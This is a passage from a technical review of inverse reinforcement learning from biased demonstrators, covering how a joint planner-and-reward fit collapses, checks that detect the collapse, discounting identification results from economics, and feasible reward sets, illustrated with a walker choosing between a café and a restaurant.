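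They reran the 2019 gridworlds with 30 trials per condition, using the original code for the older methods. Their network came close to the maximum with every demonstrator and matched or beat the known-rewards method in all twelve conditions. They suspect that the known-rewards method suffers because it makes errors twice, first when it approximates the demonstrator with a planner and again when it runs that planner backwards. The rerun isn't an exact copy of the original, since it used 5,000 maps for training and 2,000 for validation, but the result makes it hard to recommend the known-rewards method for recovering rewards on this task.

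Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a few technical conditions, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. For example, the walker who looks three steps ahead always turns left for the café worth 4. If the restaurant was worth 10 on half the training streets and 2 on the other half, the network should learn to output 6 for the restaurant. A helper using that estimate would choose the restaurant, which is the best choice given only the left turns. The proof requires new demonstrators to resemble those in the training data, and the estimate of 6 depends on how common good restaurants were there.

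The method also works outside grids, in simulated tasks with a robot arm. In some demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means that the object was at the goal throughout and 0 means no progress. One trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored zero or less.

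This took 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In a harder version of the pick-and-place task, the score fell from 0.78 with that much data to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labels each. The robot also sometimes found false peaks in the inferred reward, in places the labels didn't cover.

Dropping the planner has a drawback that these scores don't measure. An observer that infers the reward directly learns nothing explicit about how the demonstrator plans, so it can't predict what the person will do on a new street or tell them which mistake they keep making. It also can't learn without examples whose rewards are known, so an observer that has none still needs something like the optimal-start method.

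### Priors over how people behave

Instead of learning the planner from scratch, one can start with a prior over planners, which says in advance which ways of behaving are likely. Shah and colleagues suggested learning this prior from many tasks. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) takes a small step in this direction by replacing the single noise level $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$, so the model can represent someone who is careful at one junction and careless at another. But a positive $\beta(s)$, like a positive constant, can't represent a walker who regularly picks the worse meal.

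Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, go further. They imagine someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality treats each day as a fresh draw, so if the reward is known, it goes on predicting route B on the fifth day. They apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of separate choices:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

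where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. A person draws one policy and keeps it. Good policies are likelier than bad ones, but a bad habit, once seen, is expected to continue.

This changes how much a repeated mistake counts against the true reward. On the street with the café worth 4, suppose a habit is a fixed probability of turning left, and all probabilities are equally common before rewards are taken into account. The observer is deciding whether the restaurant is worth 10 or 2, with $\beta = 1$. The first left turn favours the wrong value, 2, by 4 to 1. Further left turns raise the odds, but never past about 155 to 1, because an observer who already knows the habit learns nothing from seeing it again. Under ordinary Boltzmann choice, every left turn multiplies the odds by 356. With the prior over habits, the observer still ends up favouring the wrong value,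 because that prior makes low-reward habits rare, but strong evidence from elsewhere could now outweigh the left turns.

The formula also gives the probability of a policy under each reward, $P(\pi \mid R)$, which fills the gap that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. That probability depends on how well the policy does, so the formula again assumes near-optimality, though it allows for consistent mistakes.

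A realistic task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that takes in the current state and a random vector $z$ and returns action probabilities. Each $z$ stands for one policy. They train the network without human data, rewarding it for policies that score well and differ from one another. In a grid where the agent fetches apples from a tree, one component of $z$ came to control which way the agent goes around an obstacle on its way to the tree, and another controlled its route back. After watching someone make a few moves, the observer can work out which values of $z$ fit them.

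Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted real players far better than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate human play. It adapted to each player within an episode of less than three minutes.

But the players' goal was known, so the test covers only the planning half of the problem. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that their model would infer rewards from behavior more accurately than the Boltzmann model does, but they leave that to others. They also warn that a very flexible reward function would turn the method into plain imitation.

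As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated the 2019 comparison using human demonstrators, though a small study could easily have escaped notice. Schwarzer and colleagues' demonstrators are simulated too. The closest experiment with people is Kim and colleagues' study of road crossing and overtaking, in which the policies are learned neural networks but the possible planning depths are fixed in advance. It remains untested whether a network can learn a bias from real people without having it listed beforehand, and whether the inferred reward is then any closer to what they want.

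## How does a joint fit collapse, and how does the collapse show?

Shah and colleagues normally trained their network to plan optimally before they fitted it to a biased demonstrator. To find out how much that step mattered, they also ran the joint fit without it, from arbitrary starting values. In each case they tried two ways of training. One adjusted the planner and the rewards together, and the other alternated, holding one fixed while improving the other. These are the averages over the twelve simulated demonstrators:

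| Training | Optimal start | True reward collected | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Yes | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Alternating | Yes | 85.0% | 60.7% |
| Together | No | 2.6% | 69.1% |
| Alternating | No | −3.9% | 61.0% |

The third column shows how much a perfect planner earns when it uses the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the fitted planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's next action on maps with the same rewards but different walls.

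Without the optimal start, planning with the inferred rewards earned about zero, which is what a random reward would earn, since positive and negative squares were about equally common. Yet the version that trained the planner and reward together predicted actions better than any other method in the study, for every demonstrator. Its accuracy for the optimal demonstrator was 72.4 per cent, against 63.6 with the optimal start. A researcher choosing a method by its predictions would have picked one that learned nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted. In the interview with Filan (2020), Shah described the outcome of such a fit as "nonsense", a planner and a reward that produce the right behaviour only in combination.

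The choice between training together and alternating mattered much less. With the optimal start, training together did better on ten of the twelve demonstrators, usually by two to five points. It did worse on the noisy Naive and noisy Sophisticated discounters, by 6.7 and 3.1 points. These are the two demonstrators where learning the bias from known rewards had helped most.

### How the reward drops out

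Gradient descent adjusts the rewards according to how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to them. The reward $R$ affects the loss only through the policy $\pi$ that the network outputs, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial R} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial R}.$$

If an untrained network's output hardly depends on the reward, the last factor is close to zero and the rewards barely move from their starting values. Those values contain no information about the demonstrator, so responding to them would not improve the network's predictions. The network can still improve by learning from the walls, for example that nobody tries to walk through one. Training can therefore end up close to the degenerate pair in which the planner gives the same output for every reward. The optimal start prevents this because the network already responds strongly to the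 reward when the joint fit begins.

The scores fit this explanation. Joint training without the optimal start scored 2.6 ± 3.7 per cent for all twelve demonstrators, whether optimal or myopic, noisy or not. If training had shaped the rewards to fit the behaviour, the scores should have differed at least slightly, as they did in the alternating version, where they ranged from −0.8 to −8.7. The simplest explanation is that the rewards stayed at their starting values, which were the same for all twelve demonstrators within each run. This is an inference, since Shah and colleagues don't discuss the repeated score. If it is right, their margin of ±1.0 for the average is too small, because it counts one result as twelve separate results.

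However, a planner that ignores its reward should not be able to predict 72.4 per cent of actions. The test maps had new walls, and walls don't show where the demonstrator is going. In a corridor with the best square at one end, such a planner could rule out moves into the side walls but would have to guess between the two directions. So the rewards probably gave the network some information about the goals.

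This could happen if only this network could interpret the rewards. The network's first layers turn the reward map into a second map, which the planning rounds use. Suppose those layers learn to move every value one square to the left. The joint fit can compensate by placing the restaurant's 10 one square to the right of the restaurant. The two shifts cancel, so the network predicts every turn, even after someone moves the walls. A perfect planner given the same reward map would walk to the square beside the restaurant and stay there, earning nothing.

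A code would explain the predictions but not the twelve identical scores, while an ignored reward would explain only the scores. A mistake in computing one of the columns would also explain the mismatch. Oddly, the exact planner predicted actions little better than guessing. Shah and colleagues note that several actions are often equally good, which lowers accuracy, but this alone would hardly explain such a low score. The alternating version shows collapse more clearly. It predicted about as well without the optimal start as with it, but its rewards were useless.

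### Why prediction and regularisation missed it

Any test of prediction scores the planner and the reward as a pair, so it can't detect an error in one that the other cancels. Testing on new maps doesn't help if the same planner and reward are used together there.

Shah and colleagues also relied on *L2 regularisation* to keep the planner simple. It adds the sum of the squared weights, here multiplied by 0.0001, to the loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. A network that ignores its reward can have zeros wherever the reward enters, so the penalty slightly favours the collapsed planner. The penalty also doesn't discourage codes, because a filter that flips the sign of every reward, or shifts the map by one square, has the same squared weights as one that leaves the rewards alone. Shah and colleagues applied the penalty only to the network and not to the rewards, so the fit could halve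 a weight and double the rewards, lowering the penalty without changing the behaviour.

Filan's suggestion, to penalise the weights for moving away from the optimal planner's, would make all of these changes cost something.

### Milder forms

A joint fit can also reverse the reward instead of losing it. This *sign flip* leaves every prediction unchanged. If all ten runs without the optimal start had ended this way, their score would have been strongly negative. If half had, the average would have been near zero, but the runs would have varied so much that the margin would have been about 30 points or more, not 3.7. The collapse in this experiment was therefore not a clean reversal.

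A noise parameter can absorb a preference that the reward model leaves out. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) uses this effect to detect such preferences. In its setting, a person physically corrects a robot's movement, and the robot estimates the person's rationality $\beta$ from how efficiently the push produced the change that the robot can measure. Suppose the robot's reward model includes only height above the table, and the person pushes the arm sideways and slightly upwards to keep it away from a laptop. The push is an inefficient way to raise the arm, so the estimate of $\beta$ is low. In an ordinary joint fit, this would imply that the person is careless and has weak preferences about height. The robot instead takes the low $\beta$ as a sign that the person cares about something outside the model, and learns less from the correction.

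The same thing can happen when noise varies between demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who demonstrate a task once without guidance, then again after the robot has pointed out features they neglected. Fitting a single rationality setting together with the reward assumes equal attention in both rounds. Suppose a feature has a true value of 2, and the person gives it a quarter of their attention at first and full attention later. They choose the option with that feature 62 per cent of the time in the first round and 88 per cent in the second, or 75 per cent overall. An observer that assumes full attention throughout infers a value of about 1.1. To correct this, the paper fits a separate rationality setting for each round and one reward for both.

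A joint fit can also attribute a preference to discounting. Suppose a walker must eat somewhere, plans all the way ahead, and dislikes walking enough that each step subtracts 2.5 from the reward. The café is worth 4 − 5 = −1 and the restaurant 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so the walker goes left to the café. An observer whose reward model omits the dislike of walking can explain this choice with a discount below 0.74, but will then wrongly expect the walker to choose the café again when offered a lift.

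Yao and colleagues prove that with the wrong discounts, either no reward reproduces the experts' behaviour or, under a condition on the equations, exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one. The problem is then harder to notice, because a fit can return a single answer that is wrong. This happened in their two-expert example. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong bias strength was often less harmful than assuming Boltzmann choice, but their observer considered only a small, fixed set of candidate rewards, so errors in the reward could compensate less for the wrong bias strength.

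Finally, a fit may never leave its starting assumption. Shah and colleagues' planner started out assuming an optimal demonstrator, and training moved it when that assumption was badly wrong, as it was for most of the noisy demonstrators. But for the noise-free myopic demonstrator, the joint fit recovered no more reward than assuming optimality did. Prediction improved from 54.1 to 56.1 per cent, so the weights had changed, but there is no sign in the reward score that the network had learned the short look-ahead.

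### Failures elsewhere

Collapse can also happen without a planner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies chatbot training in which one part of a network turns each answer into a list of numbers and another part scores that list. Researchers usually train the two parts together. The paper analyses what happens when, after each round, the chatbot shifts towards high-scoring answers and the network trains again on the new mix. The scores fit the data in every round, but nothing forces the underlying errors to shrink. The process either never converges or converges only to a point where the reward no longer ranks the answers. This result is theoretical, but that end point resembles the pair with zero reward.

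Economists have had trouble even proving that a joint fit has a unique answer. Fang and Wang claimed in 2015 that choices generically identify a model with hyperbolic discounting if some variables satisfy *exclusion restrictions*, which roughly means that they affect the future but not how much a person enjoys the present. Abbring and Daljord, in *A comment on "Estimating dynamic discrete choice models with hyperbolic discounting"*, found the proof incorrect and incomplete. They also found the definition of "generic" too loose, and gave an example of a model that meets it but is identified nowhere.

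### Checks, from the cheapest to the most demanding

One check before fitting is to count the unknowns. Rawat and Rust compare how many numbers a policy supplies with how many are needed to specify a discount, a reward and a set of beliefs. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies 30 and the model needs 431. Most researchers reduce the second number by assuming that rewards and beliefs depend on a few parameters, and the count shows how much the fit relies on those assumptions.

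**Checking that a fit recovers known parameters from simulated agents** is standard advice in psychology. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of a virtual agent with a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature (the $\beta$ used here) of 3. Fitting the agent's choices should return numbers close to those. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, which covers models of brain recordings and choices together, warns that a procedure can give realistic-looking results and still fail this test, and that it may recover some parameters but not others.

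The argument above implies that, for a joint fit, the simulation should also use the same starting values as the real fit, and the comparison should include the reward. Shah and colleagues could see the collapse only because they had simulated the demonstrators and knew the true rewards. Passing this test shows that the method works if the model is right. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, offer a partial warning sign that the model is wrong. Nonsensical fitted values may mean that it is missing something important, even when they improve the fit.

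**Repeating the fit with other seeds** can show that the data don't determine the reward, because runs that predict equally well can then end with different rewards. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for their road and highway rewards. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence if they all started from the same planner, since runs that never move away from their starting point will agree regardless of the data. Some runs should therefore start from a short-sighted or noisy planner instead of an optimal one.

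**The fitted planner can be tested on a different reward.** This test also follows from the argument, and it needs no new data. The test is to place a single reward on an otherwise empty map, record the planned route, then move the reward to the other side and plan again. A planner that ignores its reward will produce the same route twice. A sign-flipped planner will head away from the reward, and one with a shifted code will stop beside it. Even if the planner passes, the reward learned with it may be wrong.

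One way to detect a collapse, following Shah and colleagues, is to plan in a new world with the inferred reward and a planner that took no part in the fit. Yao and colleagues similarly tested their rewards on new tasks. It matters that the planner is separate, because the one learned in the fit would decode whatever the fit had encoded in the reward, which would hide the collapse. With real people nobody can calculate the true reward collected, but someone can still look at the plan and notice if it leads to an empty square beside a restaurant instead of to the restaurant.

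Testing a finished fit against a few independently known preferences can reveal a collapse. This extends the approach of Ghosal and colleagues, who used known rewards to calibrate a noise level, and of Rawat and Rust, who mention a player serving in a game, whose reward one can reasonably take to be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. One reliable preference, such as that the walker would rather not fall into the pond, is enough to expose a sign flip. Detecting a preference that the fit has treated as noise takes more luck, because the known preference has to involve the same feature.

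## What extra evidence tells a planning limitation from a preference?

On the original street, the walker who plans three steps ahead turns left for a café worth 4 and misses a restaurant worth 10. Steep discounting or a low opinion of the restaurant would produce the same turn. Observing that turn repeatedly wouldn't distinguish these explanations, but observing the walker's choices with the buildings in different places might.

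### Two more streets

On the long street, the café is three steps to the left and the restaurant is four steps to the right. The walker sees only the café and goes left. On the short street, each building is one step closer, so the walker sees both and goes right.

Suppose the observer tries to explain both turns by exponential discounting, with discount factor $\gamma$ and an unknown restaurant value $R$. The left turn on the long street requires $4\gamma^3 > R\gamma^4$, so $\gamma R/4$ must be below 1. The right turn on the short street requires $R\gamma^3 > 4\gamma^2$, so $\gamma R/4$ must be above 1. No combination of $R$ and $\gamma$ can explain both turns.

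Hyperbolic discounting fails too. With a rate $k$, the two turns need

$$\frac{R}{4} < \frac{1+4k}{1+3k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{R}{4} > \frac{1+3k}{1+2k}.$$

Cross-multiplying the two limits gives $(1+3k)^2 = 1+6k+9k^2$ for the lower one and $(1+4k)(1+2k) = 1+6k+8k^2$ for the upper one. The first is larger for any positive $k$, so the lower limit on $R/4$ is above the upper one. At $k=1$, for example, $R/4$ would have to be above 1.33 and below 1.25.

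The argument applies beyond this one formula. *Who Are I* (2021) defines present bias through the ratio $h(s+\Delta)/h(s)$, where $h$ is the discount function. The ratio is the share of a reward's value that survives an extra delay of $\Delta$. For a present-biased person it rises with $s$, because an extra day matters less when the reward is already far away. The walker's two turns require the opposite pattern, in which a reward loses little value when its delay grows from two steps to three and a lot when it grows from three to four. A cut-off produces this pattern. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, write limited look-ahead as a discount function that equals 1 up to $n$ steps and 0 afterwards.

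A hyperbolic discounter can make the reverse pair of turns. With $k=1$ and a restaurant worth 5.2, the discounted values on the long street are 1 for turning left and 1.04 for turning right, and on the short street they are 1.33 and 1.30. This walker chooses the restaurant from far away but the café from close by. No cut-off can produce that, because a walker who can see the restaurant at four steps can also see it at three.

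| Long street | Short street | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Three-step look-ahead, restaurant worth more than 4 |
| Right | Left | Hyperbolic discounting, restaurant worth somewhat more than 4 |
| Right | Right | Restaurant worth more than 4, with little or no discounting |
| Left | Left | Restaurant worth less than 4, or steep discounting |

### What the streets cannot exclude

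The argument assumes that the restaurant is worth the same on both streets and that the walker chooses without noise. Noise is the easier problem because it can be handled by observing many walks. An exponential discounter who is almost indifferent between the meals would go left on the long street and right on the short one about a quarter of the time, so a single pair of turns is weak evidence. But under Boltzmann choice, the walker makes each turn more than half the time only if the inequality for that turn holds, so no exponential or hyperbolic discounter can favour both left on the long street and right on the short one over many walks. At temperature 1, the short-sighted walker goes left on the long street 98 per cent of the time and right on the short one 99.8 per cent of the time.

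The reward can also include things other than the meals, such as the effort of walking. If every step has the same cost $c$, the left turn requires $R-4<c$ and the right turn requires $R-4>c$, so a constant cost can't explain both turns. But suppose the walker tires easily, so that the first three steps cost 1 each and the fourth costs 8. After these costs, the café is worth 1 and the restaurant −1 on the long street, and they are worth 2 and 7 on the short street. This walker sees everything and plans perfectly, yet makes the same turns as the short-sighted one.

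Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds no matter how many streets there are. The two streets are informative only because the observer had already narrowed the candidates to a few planners, each of which plans the same way everywhere.

Observing a demonstrator in different environments reveals more about its reward when its planner is fully known. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the reward up to a constant, because a potential-shaping bonus that has no effect on behaviour in one environment changes it in the other.

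### Changing the future and leaving the present alone

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades because they want to know how patient people are. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, credit Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that choices alone don't identify the discount factor. Once the reward for one reference action is fixed, every discount factor has exactly one reward function that fits the choices perfectly. For example, suppose a noisy walker on the original street turns left 73 per cent of the time. If the café is worth 4, the same choices fit a restaurant worth 3 with no discounting, 3.8 with a discount of 0.9 and 4.8 with a discount of 0.8. In the last case the walker prefers the restaurant but is impatient. Researchers usually avoid the question by fixing the discount at a plausible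 value such as 0.95.

The usual remedy is to find an exclusion restriction, something that affects the future but not the immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord take an example from research on an American drug insurance plan. People paid 25 per cent of their additional costs while their spending for the year was between \$275 and \$2,510, and all of their additional costs from there up to \$5,726. A prescription costs the same today for someone who has spent \$1,000 as for someone who has spent \$2,400, but the second person is about to lose the subsidy. A person who looks ahead would start to cut back before reaching the limit, while a person who ignores the future would buy the same amount at both spending levels.

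In symbols, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two such situations. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of choosing the action over the reference action, and let $F_\gamma$ be how much better the future looks after the action than after the reference action. The immediate rewards are equal, so they cancel:

$$\ell(x_1) - \ell(x_2) = \gamma\,\big[F_\gamma(x_1) - F_\gamma(x_2)\big].$$

Under the usual assumptions about noise, if the person knows the true transition probabilities, the observer can compute $F_\gamma$ from the data for any $\gamma$, so the discount is the only unknown.

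Abbring and Daljord show that this restriction often doesn't settle the discount. $F_\gamma$ depends on $\gamma$, so the equation can have several solutions. In their example with three states and two actions, the left-hand side is 0.04, and discounts of 0.34 and 0.95 both satisfy the equation. With the lower discount, the person cares less about the future but has more at stake in it. In general, the restriction leaves a finite number of possible discounts, apart from values very close to 1. The solution is unique in some common problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something for good. In their August 2026 survey, which connects this literature to IRL, Rawat and Rust slightly overstate the result by saying that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount.

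The restriction also makes the model testable. Without it, the model can fit any choices, whereas the restricted model cannot fit some patterns of choice, and observing one of them shows that an assumption has failed. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead identifies the discount factor from assumptions about the shape of the payoff function.

All of these results assume that the planner's form is known, with exponential discounting and correct beliefs. Rawat and Rust call correct beliefs a strong identifying assumption. An observer who applied these results to the walker who misjudges the ice would still infer the wrong value for the restaurant across the pond.

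### Impatience or temptation?

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend the analysis to people who are tempted by the present. Their model multiplies a reward $t$ periods away by $b\,\delta^t$, and leaves a reward available now at full value. The factor $\delta$ is ordinary patience and $b$ is present bias. (Economists usually write $\beta$ for $b$.)

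Someone with $b=0.7$ and $\delta=0.95$ and someone with $b=0.95$ and $\delta=0.7$ both multiply a reward in the next period by 0.665, so choices between now and the next period don't distinguish them. But a helper would want to treat them differently, because the first is fairly patient but keeps giving in to immediate rewards, while the second doesn't care much about later ones. Separating them takes at least three periods, since the weights on a reward two periods away are 0.63 and 0.47.

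With two suitable exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs of $b$ and $\delta$ fit the data, and in the three-period example just one does. But Abbring and colleagues find that realistic amounts of data give a good estimate of the product $b\delta$ and rather poor estimates of each factor, because the two are almost interchangeable in the equations. Their analysis also covers only people who foresee their own temptation. They recommend evidence closer to what defines present bias, such as preference reversals and a willingness to pay for commitment.

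Experiments can look for reversals directly. *Temptation* (2024) compares decisions that people make on a Monday, when both the coming Wednesday and the one after it are in the future, with decisions they make on the first Wednesday. Like the two streets, this keeps the options the same and changes only how far away they are. The gap is two days because a full week might measure present bias more accurately, but more participants would drop out.

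An example from Skalse and Abate shows how commitment adds something. A gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit of 30 arrives one step after the exercise. For a hyperbolic discounter with $k=1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ in advance. At the gym door, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the person goes home. Different planners would respond in different ways:

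- A Naive discounter buys the membership and doesn't use it.
- A Sophisticated discounter expects to go home and doesn't buy. But this person would sign a contract that *forced* them to exercise, at any price below 2.
- A planner who looks only one step ahead, without discounting, sees −1 and −16 and doesn't buy. Given a free membership, the same person would be at the door, see −16 and 30, and exercise.

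The short-sighted person and the Sophisticated one both turn down an ordinary membership, but they respond differently to the free membership and the binding contract. As of 2020, Abbring and colleagues knew of no study that had formally used willingness to commit to identify such a model. Willingness to commit also doesn't reveal the Naive discounter, who sees no need for commitment.

Evidence of this sort may be necessary. Skalse and Abate prove that observing someone who discounts non-exponentially does not, in general, give an IRL algorithm enough information to work out that person's best policy.

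### Rewards the observer already knows

A prize of known value can distinguish a walker who tires from one who can't see four steps ahead. If a prize that everyone agrees is worth 1,000 sits at the end of the long street, the tired walker will go and get it, but the short-sighted one will still turn left. This test works only if the observer knows the prize's value independently of the walk. Shah and colleagues' known-rewards method uses the same kind of evidence to train a whole planner.

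Rawat and Rust explain that if the discount and the transition probabilities are known, knowing the reward for a single "anchor" action in every state determines all the other rewards. They describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial fiction in instalments. Readers can always stop, and the researchers assume that stopping is worth exactly 0, now and afterwards. That fixes the scale for everything else, so the fit can separate enjoyment of the current chapter from hopes for later ones.

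A wrong anchor can't be detected from behaviour, because the model still fits perfectly. But the estimated rewards are wrong, and predictions for a changed environment may be too. If the anchor treats stopping mid-story as neutral when it actually bothers people, a reader who continues only to avoid that irritation will look like one who enjoys the chapter.

### Watching people think

The observer can also try to see the planning itself. In the first version of the café example, three pairs of planner and reward were almost equally plausible after one left turn. Suppose that signs on the two buildings give their values, and that a camera records which signs the walker reads before setting off. If the walker never looks at the restaurant's sign, the two far-sighted explanations are ruled out, and the restaurant is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. If the walker reads it and still goes left,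 the short-sighted explanations are ruled out, and the observer is 99.7 per cent sure that the restaurant is worth 2. Evidence of what a person considered therefore helps the observer interpret the choice, but it doesn't reveal the value of something the person never considered.

Psychologists call this *process tracing*. In a task called Mouselab-MDP, which Callaway, Lieder and colleagues developed, people plan a route through a network of points with hidden rewards and pay a small fee for each reward they click to reveal. The clicks show how far ahead people look, in what order they check the points, and when they stop. Jain and colleagues developed a method for inferring a person's planning strategy from the clicks and tracking how it changes with practice. In *Measuring the Costs of Planning* (2020), Felso, Jain and Lieder applied Bayesian IRL to the clicks to estimate how effortful each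 person finds it to consider outcomes further ahead. Their results suggest that some apparent present bias may come from this effort.

Where people look depends on what they want as well as on how they plan. A walker who already knows that the restaurant is bad has no reason to read its sign. The Mouselab task avoids much of this problem because the experimenter sets the rewards and hides them at the start, so nobody can skip a point out of dislike. Gaze and response times are easier to collect in ordinary life but harder to interpret. People can look at something without taking it in, and a slow decision may mean the person searched far ahead or that the two options were nearly equal.

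### Several people and a range of answers

Yao and colleagues used several demonstrators who share a reward but discount it differently. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also assume a shared reward, but they don't model the demonstrators' planning at all. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer only declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible result. The method then keeps every reward function that respects all the limits:

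$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_k \Big\{\, r : \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \Big\},$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. They call the result a *feasible reward set*. Its conditions are linear in the reward, so standard optimisation software can handle small problems.

Suppose the observer assumes that the short-sighted walker on the long street never loses more than 6. Turning left loses $R-4$, so the restaurant's value $R$ is at most 10. A second person with the same tastes, whom the observer trusts to plan perfectly, turns right, so $R$ is at least 4. Knowing that $R$ is between 4 and 10 is enough to recommend the restaurant, even though the observer doesn't know why the first walker went left.

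Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of the time on state–action pairs that nobody had tried before, and has a limit below $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs already visited. This condition is demanding, since with 200 pairs visited and a tenth of the time spent on new ones, the limit has to be under 0.0005 on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. They also prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if no single demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the possibilities.

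They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, some of them shortcuts. In one condition, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They scored each inferred reward by how far the truly best policy fell short under it, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score improved from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method that models mistakes as random slips barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to the detours that most demonstrators took. The comparison is a little unfair to the standard method, which used a fixed noise level of 1 for every demonstrator.

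They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five tools. The correct answer received a higher learned score than a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the standard method. Giving every answer the same score would have resulted in 50 per cent.

A feasible set always contains a constant reward, under which no behaviour is a mistake. To choose a more useful reward, the method picks the one that scores the demonstrators furthest above a policy the observer knows to be much worse, such as random behaviour or the language model before training. This adds one more normative assumption, though a mild one.

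The declared limits matter more. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues accept that these limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on withheld data. Their guarantees hold only if the limits don't exclude the true reward. If the observer of the long street had declared that the short-sighted walker never loses more than 1, the observer would have inferred that the restaurant was worth between 4 and 5. Both turns would fit that range, so the observer would have no sign from them that the true value is 10.
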